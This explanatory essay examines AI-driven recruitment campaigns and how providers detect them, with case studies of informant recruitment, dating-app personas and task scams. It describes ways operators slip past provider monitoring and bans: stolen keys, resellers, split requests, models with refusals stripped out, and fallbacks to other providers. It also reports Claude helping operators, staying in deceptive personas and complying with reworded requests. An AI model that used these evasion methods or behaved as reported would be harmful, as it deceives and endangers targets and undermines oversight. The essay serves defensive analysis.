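# Self-hosted open-weight models and the detection of AI recruitment campaigns

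## What is AI recruitment, and who is in a position to notice it?

AI recruitment is the use of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find people, win them over and direct them to do something for somebody else. A recruitment campaign is an organised effort to recruit many people. The person or group running it is the operator, and anyone who agrees to act for the operator, knowingly or not, is a recruit. Recruits can be informants, couriers, gig workers, money mules (people who pass someone else's money through their own bank accounts) or other helpers. Operators filled all these roles long before language models existed, but a model can write to hundreds of strangers and keep every conversation going without a large staff.

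Two kinds of company are best placed to notice such a campaign. The provider is the company whose servers run the model and receive the prompts (the text users send to the model). The platform is the social network, messaging service, dating app or job site where the operator approaches the target. Payment firms, the targets themselves and the police may also notice signs of the campaign, usually later. Any of them can create friction, which is anything that takes time, money, people or secrecy from a campaign, or stops it.

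### The stages of a campaign

A hypothetical operator wants to pay thirty people in one city to collect sealed parcels and carry them across town without asking who sent them. The operator uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and which customers access through an app or a programming interface.

Recruitment begins with choosing targets. The operator asks the model to sort public profiles to find people who have free afternoons and need cash. The targets don't know about this yet, but the provider receives both the profiles and the instruction. The platform may see an account that opens an unusual number of profiles, or nothing if the operator gathered them elsewhere.

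Next, the operator creates personas, the invented identities it will write under. In this example, they are a handful of cheerful dispatchers at a small, fictional delivery firm. The provider sees a request for several life stories that share an employer, and the platform sees new accounts and the phone numbers, devices and network addresses linked to them. Discovering the campaign at this stage, before it has contacted any targets, is called pre-launch detection. The provider has an unusually good view of this stage because the planning passes through its servers, while every other party can see at most a few new accounts.

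Once a target has been contacted, the platform sees who writes to whom and how many people receive similar messages, and the target can ignore, answer or report the message. If the target replies, those replies must be sent to the model for it to answer them, so the model's provider receives both sides of the conversation. The platform can also read the conversation unless it uses end-to-end encryption, in which case it sees only the traffic pattern. A target sees only their own conversation and cannot tell that a hundred other people are talking to the same dispatcher.

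When a target agrees, the operator may ask for a name, an address and bank details. The recruit is also likely to mention the new job at this point to a friend or parent, who may be more suspicious than the recruit was. Payments go through a bank, a payment app or a cryptocurrency exchange, which can't see the chat but can see one payer sending similar sums to thirty people with no evident connection. The provider may see nothing of this stage, because transferring money doesn't require a language model.

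The last stage is the task itself. A courier picks up and delivers a parcel in public, where a neighbour or a police officer can see it happen. If the police stop the courier, they may find the whole conversation on the courier's phone. The provider sees the task only if the model also gives the instructions during it.

A party in a position to notice a recruitment campaign may still miss it, because an honest delivery firm would send much the same messages to much the same people. The courier campaign can be recognized by the combination of several dispatchers with the same back-story, one script used under different names, and a firm that nobody can find. A party that sees one message at a time will mostly see an ordinary job offer.

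### Open-weight and self-hosted models

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer produces by training. To answer a prompt, a computer loads the file and runs a long calculation on the prompt and the weights. The prompt therefore has to reach that computer, and whoever controls the computer can ordinarily read it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers send prompts to their servers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps its leading models closed but has released a smaller family, gpt-oss, with open weights.

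A self-hosted model is an open-weight model that runs on hardware the operator owns or rents, so no provider receives the prompts. Not all open-weight models are self-hosted. Many companies run them for paying customers, whose provider is then the hosting company rather than the model's developer.

### From the provider's app to the operator's own machine

An operator can use a model through a chatbot app, on a computer on their own premises, or through several arrangements in between. These differ in who can read the prompts, who can cut off the service, and what records are kept.

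A provider keeps the most records when people use its own app. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Claude's developer, Anthropic, removes a consumer's chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems flag the chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send the prompts, which is how an operator would run a hundred conversations at once. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and the logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same 30-day period for its API and the same longer periods for flagged material.

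Some business customers obtain zero data retention, under which the provider discards the prompt and the answer once it has served the request. OpenAI grants this only after approval, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models on every service that carries them, including cloud resellers, with a temporary exception for eligible business customers. An operator with a throwaway account is unlikely to qualify for either company's exemption.

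When a model is sold through a reseller, who can detect abuse depends largely on whose computers run the model. The cloud company DigitalOcean does not store inputs or outputs when its customers use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but Anthropic may still run risk classifiers on prompts that reach its models this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles abuse detection for such models itself. According to the European cloud edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days and does not pass the retained text to OpenAI. The rule exempts OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so a customer's choice between two OpenAI models in the same cloud can determine whether AWS stores flagged prompts.

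OpenRouter forwards each request to one of many companies that run models. It stores only metadata, such as the length of the prompt and answer and the response time, unless the customer opts in. It makes exceptions for suspected child abuse material and for certain endpoints where it or the company running the model may keep text to prevent abuse. OpenRouter says each of these companies has its own retention rules.

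Companies specialising in hosting open-weight models tend to keep little customer data. Together AI turns on zero data retention by default for new organisations, but still keeps account details, billing records, token counts (a measure of text length), model names and timestamps. Fireworks' *Zero data retention* describes a similar default for open models, in which prompts exist only in volatile memory while the request runs. However, one Fireworks interface stores conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. These policies cover what is kept after a request and do not rule out automated screening while it runs.

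An operator who rents bare hardware and installs a model on it is self-hosting. The hardware provider, usually a cloud company, knows who pays and which machines they use, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that such companies do not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep their systems working or to comply with the law. They can ask what the machines are for, but the answer is hard to check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) adds that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

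*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) compared what outsiders can see of AI agents in four kinds of deployment. It found that a fully local deployment, on the operator's own hardware, has no billing relationship and no third party who can see the agent's activity. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control. A recruitment campaign differs in that it consists almost entirely of talking to strangers, which an escaped system may have no reason to do. The paper also notes that, for locally run agents, reports from people who dealt with them may be the only record visible from outside, and this applies directly to recruitment.

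| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who can cut service off | What records remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider | Account and chats; flagged chats for up to two years at Anthropic |
| Programming interface | The provider | The provider | Account and billing; text for up to 30 days by default at OpenAI and Anthropic, longer if flagged |
| Interface with zero retention | The provider's automated systems, in passing | The provider | Account, billing and safety signals; text only in exceptional cases |
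| Reseller | The reseller, the developer or both, depending on who runs the model | The reseller, and the developer if it runs the model | Billing at the reseller; text according to the rules for each model |
| Third company hosting an open-weight model | The host, in passing | The host | Account, billing and metadata; text if the customer uses a storage feature |
| Rented hardware | The operator; the landlord only with permission, for maintenance or under legal order | The landlord | Customer identity, payments and machine use |
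| Owned hardware | The operator | No AI or cloud company | Whatever the operator keeps on disk |

### Refusals, monitoring and enforcement

People often use "safeguards" to refer to three different mechanisms: refusals built into a model's weights, monitoring by its host, and account-level enforcement.

Models refuse some requests because they were trained to. This tendency is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it too, but it is easily lost when the model is modified. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sokhansani of 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts, and the modified variants complied with 80%. Those figures cover unsafe prompts in general and are a poor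 guide to requests about couriers. Even an unmodified model has little reason to refuse a request for a friendly message about a delivery job.

Provider-side monitoring includes a provider's classifiers, account checks and investigations, and the resulting bans and tips. Much of it starts with a usage classifier, an automated system that labels prompts or answers as likely misuse. AWS says its classifier assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Usage classifiers can work without storing prompts or answers. When Anthropic grants zero retention on its strongest models, its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

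Stored logs help reveal patterns across interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing zero-retention safety systems judge each interaction on its own. It previews an extension, Private Safety Processing, meant to connect related interactions while sending OpenAI only a limited signal about the kind of risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection means storing data long enough to correlate it "across time and accounts", and offers large customers a version that keeps the logs in their own cloud and sends warnings to their own staff. Both companies were mainly concerned with cyberattacks, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to recruitment, where individual messages are more mundane and more of the evidence lies in repetition. Zero retention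 without some substitute for stored logs should therefore weaken detection of people who dispatch couriers more than it weakens detection of a single blatant request.

Enforcement is what the company does with that knowledge, and it requires an account to act on. The provider can ban the customer, as AWS can suspend one who ignores its questions about suspected abuse. It can also send a tip, which is information about a campaign passed between providers, platforms, researchers and authorities. It may later publish a threat report, a public description of misuse it found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is one, though recruitment is not among its seven categories of harm. The operator loses working time after a ban. A campaign's running share is the fraction of time in which it can operate rather than rebuild. If the courier campaign runs for nine days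 and then spends a day rebuilding on a new account, its running share is 90%.

Self-hosting usually removes both provider-side monitoring and enforcement, but limited enforcement is still possible on rented hardware. Although the company renting out the hardware never sees the prompts, it can close the account if the police or a platform give it a reason. This depends on someone else noticing the campaign first, and it isn't possible on owned hardware, where there is no account to close.

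So the comparison should hold the operator, targets, platform and parcels constant and change only where the model runs, from a provider's servers to the operator's own machines. The model keeps its refusals except where the operator weakens or removes them, but the provider can no longer monitor the operator's use or ban the operator. The question is how much friction the campaign loses by this move, and how much the platform, the payment firm, the targets and the police still impose.

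## How does an AI provider find a recruitment campaign, and what does it miss?

A provider usually starts with one flagged exchange, an account that behaves oddly, or a tip from outside the company, and its staff have to work out whether it is part of a campaign. The investigations in published threat reports follow much the same steps. Software screens the traffic, staff link related accounts and read their messages, the company bans the accounts, and engineers write new detection rules based on the operator's habits.

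### From a flagged exchange to a ban

Usage classifiers do the first sorting, because a large provider has too much traffic for people to read. Some classifiers also block requests immediately, but their flags help find campaigns mainly by giving staff leads to investigate. In May 2026, a biological safety classifier at Anthropic blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, staff investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

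Leads also come from users and other companies. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines proactive detection with user reports. User reports are unlikely to help much with recruitment, because a target who chats with a recruiter on a dating app doesn't know which model writes the messages, or whether a model writes them, and would complain to the app. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from another company, WhatsApp.

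The provider next has to find out which accounts belong together. Anthropic describes this work most fully for illicit distillation, in which a rival lab covertly sends Claude enormous numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The labs usually use proxy services, which pass other people's requests through their own accounts. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in the metadata and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. In one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the common features were residential proxies (which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

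Text can also link accounts. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, but the operator's program always asked for the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The courier campaign from the previous section would leave a similar trace if every dispatcher account sent the model the same standing instructions about the same fictional delivery firm.

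Linking works badly when the account doesn't belong to the operator. Anthropic describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. The hacker's requests were mixed in with the rightful owners', so they appeared to come from legitimate customers. Resellers also make linking harder. One account that looked like a single user relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a habit found in its traffic might belong to any of them.

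Operators can also split their work across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, asked for one small improvement to the code and then abandoned the account. OpenAI still caught this operator through its automated detection of cyber abuse. A recruitment campaign split this way may be harder to detect, because even a fragment of malware may show what the program does, while a fragment of a recruitment campaign may be only a polite question about somebody's free afternoons.

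Once investigators have a group of accounts, they read the exchanges, search the web and social media for the same text, and compare what they find with public reporting. In these exchanges, operators sometimes reveal who they are and how they work. Anthropic reported that several Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude. OpenAI found that the staff of one influence operation had used ChatGPT to write what appeared to be a performance review, with timelines and instructions for maintaining the fake accounts.

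OpenAI learned of one front organisation, the Social Research Center, from internal reports that its operators had produced with ChatGPT. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers OpenAI's October 2026 report on the organisation, whose operators had tricked people in Latin America into working for it. These employees interviewed regional experts and wrote reports for its website, and OpenAI judged that they had no idea they were working for a Russian operation. Such internal reports need checking, though, because the same operators asked ChatGPT to find local incidents for which they could falsely claim credit.

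In the last step, enforcement, a provider can warn, suspend or ban a customer. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country. It then builds detections around the operation's "behavioral signature", the habits likely to persist when the same people open new accounts.

Published totals of banned accounts have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic's January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and its July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

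These totals contain almost no information about recruitment. They combine breaches of the usage policy with breaches of the terms of service and accounts from unsupported countries. They also count accounts rather than campaigns, so the fake-news operator in Bangladesh would add 29 to the total and the distillation pool described above would add nearly 5,000. Users appealed against 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or about 11%, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. The rise could mean that Anthropic banned more accounts by mistake, or only that more people with a good case appealed.

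### What a provider can see before launch

Anthropic claims a clear advantage over social networks, which usually find an influence operation once its content is already circulating. Operators use Claude to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material, so Anthropic may see an operation while they are still building it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned the account of an operator who was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region and had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. The project was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

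Anthropic says this advantage is limited because its view of an influence operation ends when the operation goes live. Once an article written with Claude appears on a website, the company depends on public sources and data from other firms to find out how many people read it.

Recruitment differs here because the provider can see the target's replies for as long as the model helps answer them. Even then, the provider may see a promise to pay but never learn whether the money arrived.

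Seeing a campaign early also depends on the operator using the model to plan it. In a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic found through a tip from outside researchers, most of the planning seems to have taken place before anyone typed a prompt. A provider has much less to notice in advance if a recruiter already has a list of names and a script and uses the model only to translate.

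### Informants in Syria

The clearest published example of a model helping to recruit informants is an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-14010. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for actors it has caught abusing AI. The operator worked in Chinese and wanted information about Uyghur units in the newly formed Syrian Army. The Chinese government designates these units as terrorist. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government and judges, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security.

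The operator first collected messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, using tools unrelated to Claude. Claude then turned this material into structured records in Chinese. It matched identities across platforms, mapped who knew whom, and profiled people by possible vulnerabilities, such as money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment with the cause. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic notes that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

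Claude used these profiles to score candidates by how approachable they seemed. It planned an approach lasting several days and drafted the messages in Syrian Arabic, a dialect the operator couldn't write. When targets replied, it translated the replies in real time and advised on what to say next. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the drafts for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological plausibility. Some targets were offered payment for reports on the units. Finally, Claude formatted the results for the operator's superiors, and Anthropic suspects a case officer was meant to take over from there.

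Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and would not generate fake personas on a large scale. But it did enough of the other tasks for someone who didn't know Arabic to keep up a credible recruitment effort. Anthropic banned the accounts and now tracks the operator's digital signature, but it doesn't report how many people the operator approached, whether any agreed, or how long the operation ran before the ban.

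In this case the preparation was much more incriminating than the messages. A request for help writing to strangers in Syrian Arabic could easily come from an aid worker or journalist, but very few people need a list of soldiers' acquaintances ranked by financial stress and by whether they have family in Xinjiang. The targets, WhatsApp and Telegram never saw that list. The provider had the best evidence in the case, yet the operator still got as far as holding live conversations and offering money.

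### Dating personas and hired humans

GTG-15001 was a far larger, commercial operation. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 170,000 a day and an average of up to 94 per person.

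Users swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with nothing to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could extend with in-app coins. Claude's instructions were to never disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

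The real people were gig workers, who are the recruits in this case. The studio invited them to appear on live video and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do. They also chatted with users. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies, and when the worker tapped one, Claude was stopped from answering automatically. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow-back. Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote the invitations, so the case shows more about how a model and hired workers can share a job than about how the workers were recruited.

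Detection was difficult because the instructions read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, which many developers build openly. Neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character, including when a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

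Other evidence was easier to interpret. The studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers and many throwaway organisations, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches accounts on such networks. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that became active only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, which is hard to explain innocently. Anthropic doesn't say which evidence it found first, but a provider that had only the chats would have had a much weaker case.

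It would also have seen only part of the operation, because the reply suggestions and the profile pictures came from other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point about a Chinese influence operator and notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Operators also mix methods within one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined an automated chatbot with prompts typed by hand. A detection rule based on machine-like regularity would match only the automated part of such an operation.

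### Laptop hosts and paid likes

Two of the cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report concern offers of work. In one, the operators tried to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. OpenAI could not determine who or where they were, but their behaviour matched schemes that others have publicly attributed to North Korea. A worker who pretends to live in the United States needs someone there to receive the company's laptop and keep it running, so the worker can control it from abroad. The operators used ChatGPT to write text about recruiting people for this role. They also produced what looked like job postings for contractors in other parts of the world, who would fill in applications and operate the equipment.

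Some apparent contractors also used ChatGPT, both for help with job applications and to draft messages to the core operators about their pay and the personas they were supposed to use. OpenAI could therefore see both the recruiters and the recruits, which is unusual, but it saw the recruits only because they happened to use ChatGPT too. OpenAI says that building AI into every step probably made the operators more efficient and also exposed more of their work. It says it can't judge how well the scheme succeeded.

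The other case, which OpenAI named "Wrong Number", was a task scam, a fraud in which victims believe they have been hired to do small online jobs. The operators probably worked from Cambodia. They offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts, and encouraged people who accepted to recruit others. They made these offers in languages including English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. One text message offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, though OpenAI found online sellers charging less than $10 for a thousand.

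Recruits moved from the text message to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. There, the operators kept them enthusiastic by talking about earnings and bonuses, and sometimes by sending a small payment. At least once, they used ChatGPT to invent a group conversation in which several personas discussed how much they were making. The operators then demanded money, either as a deposit to unlock better-paid tasks or as a cryptocurrency purchase that the company would supposedly refund. The deposit could reach several hundred dollars.

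The operators used ChatGPT mostly for translation. They pasted in recruits' messages to read them in Chinese, then pasted in their own replies to translate them into the recruits' languages. Cold messages were a minority of the output, and the routine introductions on WhatsApp and Telegram didn't seem to come from OpenAI's models. A provider that looked only for job advertisements written by a model would have missed most of this campaign. The translations also showed OpenAI what the recruits wrote, including demands for refunds. From these, OpenAI knows that at least some people paid, though it couldn't estimate how many.

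One of the text messages went to an OpenAI investigator, apparently because the operators had picked British numbers at random. OpenAI doesn't say whether it already knew of the campaign. An operator who chose targets more carefully would be unlikely to make this mistake.

The same report describes a smaller attempt to recruit informants. Chinese-speaking users posed as staff of a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group and had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy, as well as offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone received these offers, and judged from the users' activity that few targets had answered. The offers to buy classified documents are hard to explain innocently, but the interview offer could pass for ordinary business because research firms pay experts for interviews every day, even if $2,000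 an hour is generous.

### Why recruitment is hard to classify

A classifier reads text, but recruitment is often harmful because of a fact the text doesn't contain. The employer may not exist, the woman on the dating app may be a program, or the research firm may belong to an intelligence service. The messages themselves are courtship, job advertising and translation, which are among the most common things people ask a model to write. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with military uses despite European export controls. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane".

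The company argues from its biology cases that when a technique serves both medicine and weapons, software can't reliably infer the user's intent, so no classifier can allow all the good uses and stop all the bad ones. It wants to supplement classifiers with evidence about who the customer is, and to keep data long enough to find misuse. The argument applies fairly well to recruitment, though there are far more legitimate recruiters and lonely people than virologists.

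The rarity of bad cases makes this worse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a million accounts use a model to write job offers and that 100 of them belong to covert campaigns. A classifier flags 90% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will then produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts deserves a ban. The provider could ban every flagged account and lose thousands of honest customers, or have its investigators read more than 10,000 accounts to find the 90 that should be banned.

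Linking accounts helps because it supplies a second piece of evidence. Suppose the provider also checks whether an account shares its payment details and script with accounts under other names, and that this check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it. If the provider flags only accounts that fail both checks, it flags 81 covert accounts and about 100 honest ones, so nearly half of the flags are correct. But it now misses 19 covert accounts instead of 10. The gain would be smaller in practice because real signals are seldom independent, but it is the basic reason providers want to link accounts and keep logs. Stolen keys and resellers help a campaign because they make the second check less reliable.

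Refusals don't make up for what a provider's detection misses, because the model judges the request in front of it, and an operator can reword that request or split it up. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic admits that in a related case the model complied across many sessions without any intervention. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after spreading the work over smaller sessions. Recruitment tends to be split up even when no one plans it, because a conversation with a target is a series of short messages over days or weeks.

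Some recruiting doesn't contain an offer. Anthropic links another of its cases to an exiled Iranian opposition group, and its heading describes an operation to impersonate real people and "recruit inside Iran". The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The instruction to impersonate a particular living person is far more revealing than any single reply, which is just a political opinion, but that instruction appears only once, at the beginning.

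### The missing denominator

Threat reports don't show what share of recruitment campaigns the providers catch, because they count only the campaigns that were caught. According to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. That count is consistent with a detection rate of about 80%, if OpenAI missed ten other networks, or about 9%, if it missed 400.

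The reports don't give a full count of the campaigns caught, either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse. It also lists its recruitment cases under different categories, with the Syrian operation under surveillance, the dating apps under fraud and the cloned activist under influence operations. A reader can collect them by hand, as here, but can't tell how many similar cases the company left out.

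The reported cases probably lean towards careless operators. Investigators could identify people who named their employers in the chat, wrote staff reviews with the model or sent a scam message to someone at OpenAI. An operator who kept the plan in a notebook and asked the model only for translations would be harder to find, and would therefore be missing from the reports. Both companies also found that most influence operations drew little genuine response, but that finding may be skewed too. Operations caught early have had little time to find an audience, and the ones nobody caught may have done better or worse.

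An increase in reported cases is ambiguous for the same reason. If next year's reports contain twice as many recruitment campaigns, there may be more campaigns, detection may have improved, or a company may have decided to write about them.

A provider could get closer to a real rate by searching a defined body of traffic instead of waiting for leads. Anthropic did something similar in biology when it searched a month of traffic linked to state bodies it regards as adversaries. It identified about 35 separate projects, and most were everyday civilian research, though some could also have been put to harmful use. The search could find only what its methods could recognise, and it covered customers the company already had reason to examine. The equivalent for recruitment would be to take a random sample of accounts that write to strangers about work, money or romance, and have investigators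 read each one closely enough to decide whether the employer or suitor was real.

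## How much does a ban cost a campaign that stays on hosted models?

Self-hosting can spare an operator only the obstacles that the provider creates, and the most serious of these is a ban. Moving to their own machines therefore helps operators a great deal if a ban usually ends a campaign, but only a little if they are usually back at work within a few days. Most of the published cases concern propagandists, scammers, virologists and AI companies copying a rival's model, and only a few concern recruiters. But a banned recruiter, like the others, must first find another way to reach a model.

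### What the operator loses

Suppose a provider closes the account behind the courier campaign. The operator can no longer generate replies and loses any prepaid credit, along with the chats, instructions and memory saved in the account. But the operator keeps the fictional delivery firm and the dispatchers' profiles on the messaging app, and can copy the conversations with recruits from the app into a new account, so the recruits notice only a delay in the replies.

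How much work an operator loses in a ban depends on where they kept it. Anthropic reports that influence operations increasingly put their methods in persistent memory files instead of typing them into each prompt. One operator, whom it links to government officials in the United Arab Emirates, kept a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with a master file that gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. A Chinese state security bureau wrote up its procedure as a manual. Operators who work this way can give the same files to a new account or to another company's model. Someone who had built a campaign inside one long chat would have to reconstruct much more.

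Spare accounts further reduce what a campaign loses from a ban. If the 29 Claude accounts of the fake-news operator in Bangladesh were interchangeable, banning one would have removed about 3% of the operator's access. A provider therefore has good reason to link an operator's accounts first and ban them all together. Anthropic says the operator rotated accounts to get around usage limits and detection, but doesn't say whether it had banned any of them earlier, so the number of accounts isn't evidence that the operator kept returning after bans.

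That operator also used a separate script to queue YouTube videos at least a month ahead, so finished videos could keep appearing after the ban. A recruitment campaign can schedule its opening messages in the same way, but it can't prepare answers to replies it hasn't received.

Judging by their own messages, the scammers behind the fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. If those figures are right, a day without a model could cost them up to several thousand dollars. The loss would probably be smaller, because people did part of the work and could go on typing, though more slowly and in worse Indonesian. Even so, such an operation has a strong reason to come back quickly.

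### Coming back

The return with the clearest timeline is that of the research platform for virologists described in the previous section. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had carried the platform's traffic around Anthropic's regional blocks. The operator had access again within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its users were still reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention. The ban was fairly thorough but delayed the operator only briefly. However, the operator had technical skill and customers to serve, and a small recruitment outfit might have neither.

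Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had less to rebuild when Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier, and it "quickly" moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say how long the move took. At its peak, the distillation campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. At that rate, a single account could handle a recruitment campaign with a hundred open conversations, each needing eight model-written replies a day. A recruiter therefore has far fewer accounts to replace than Alibaba did, but also far less money to replace them.

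A Russian influence operation known as "Stop News" took longer to reappear, or at least to be caught again. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and reported a second round of bans in October 2025, after finding new accounts that wrote for the same fake news outlets. The operation was active by January 2025, when its TikTok account was showing an AI-generated newsreader. But the newsreader apparently came from another company's tool, so it doesn't show when the operation regained access to ChatGPT.

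In the meantime, the operation had started generating far fewer images with ChatGPT and making more short videos. Its main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025, though a linked YouTube channel had collected about 255,000 views. The ban may not explain the small following, because OpenAI has also lowered its estimate of the original operation's reach, and the audience may never have been large.

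Scam centres are more like recruitment campaigns, since they too have to keep strangers talking. OpenAI says that they very often try to restart after a disruption, with some of their habits changed. After WhatsApp banned the "investment groups" of one centre, probably in Cambodia, the operators told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. The targets could see that the groups had gone, so the operators needed an excuse. They would not need one if a model provider banned them, because the targets never knew about the provider.

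These cases are relevant to recruitment because an account that can write propaganda can also write job offers, and its seller need not know which it will be used for. However, a recruiter depends on particular people staying interested, and someone who has been promised a parcel job may find another one if the dispatcher goes quiet for a week. Alibaba had no recruits to keep and could change whatever it liked, but a recruiter can't change every habit after a ban. The recruits already know the name of the delivery firm and the dispatchers' stories, so the campaign has to keep using them in its new account, where the provider can look for them.

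### Resellers and second providers

A banned operator can buy access from a reseller instead of opening another account. Resellers sell access through accounts they control, including some opened under false identities and some stolen from legitimate customers. When a provider bans one of these accounts, the reseller can move its customers to another, so the reseller does most of the work of recovering from the ban. Several buyers often share the same pool of accounts. For example, some of the accounts available to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers.

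An operator who uses a reseller gives up some secrecy. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude", sent its customers' prompts to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. Other resellers save and sell their customers' conversations. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from such vendors in its training pipeline. An operator who ran a courier campaign through one of these services could be giving recruits' names and addresses to strangers. Anthropic doesn't report what resellers charge, so the financial cost of a ban to an operator who uses them is unknown.

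Operators can also go to a different provider. In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called "A2Z", and in 2025 it learned that the same actor was linked to an operation that Anthropic had since exposed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the actor turned to Anthropic's Claude because of the ban or was already using both companies' models. Another propagandist, in an operation aimed at African audiences, wrote articles with ChatGPT and appears to have experimented with Google's Gemini for images, according to OpenAI.

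Using several providers protects a campaign only if one can do another's job. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for separate tasks, so losing Claude would still have stopped its personas' messages until it found a replacement. The virology platform was better protected because its developer had built an automatic fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. If a recruitment campaign had a similar fallback for its conversations, a ban by one provider might make its messages somewhat worse for a few days without interrupting them.

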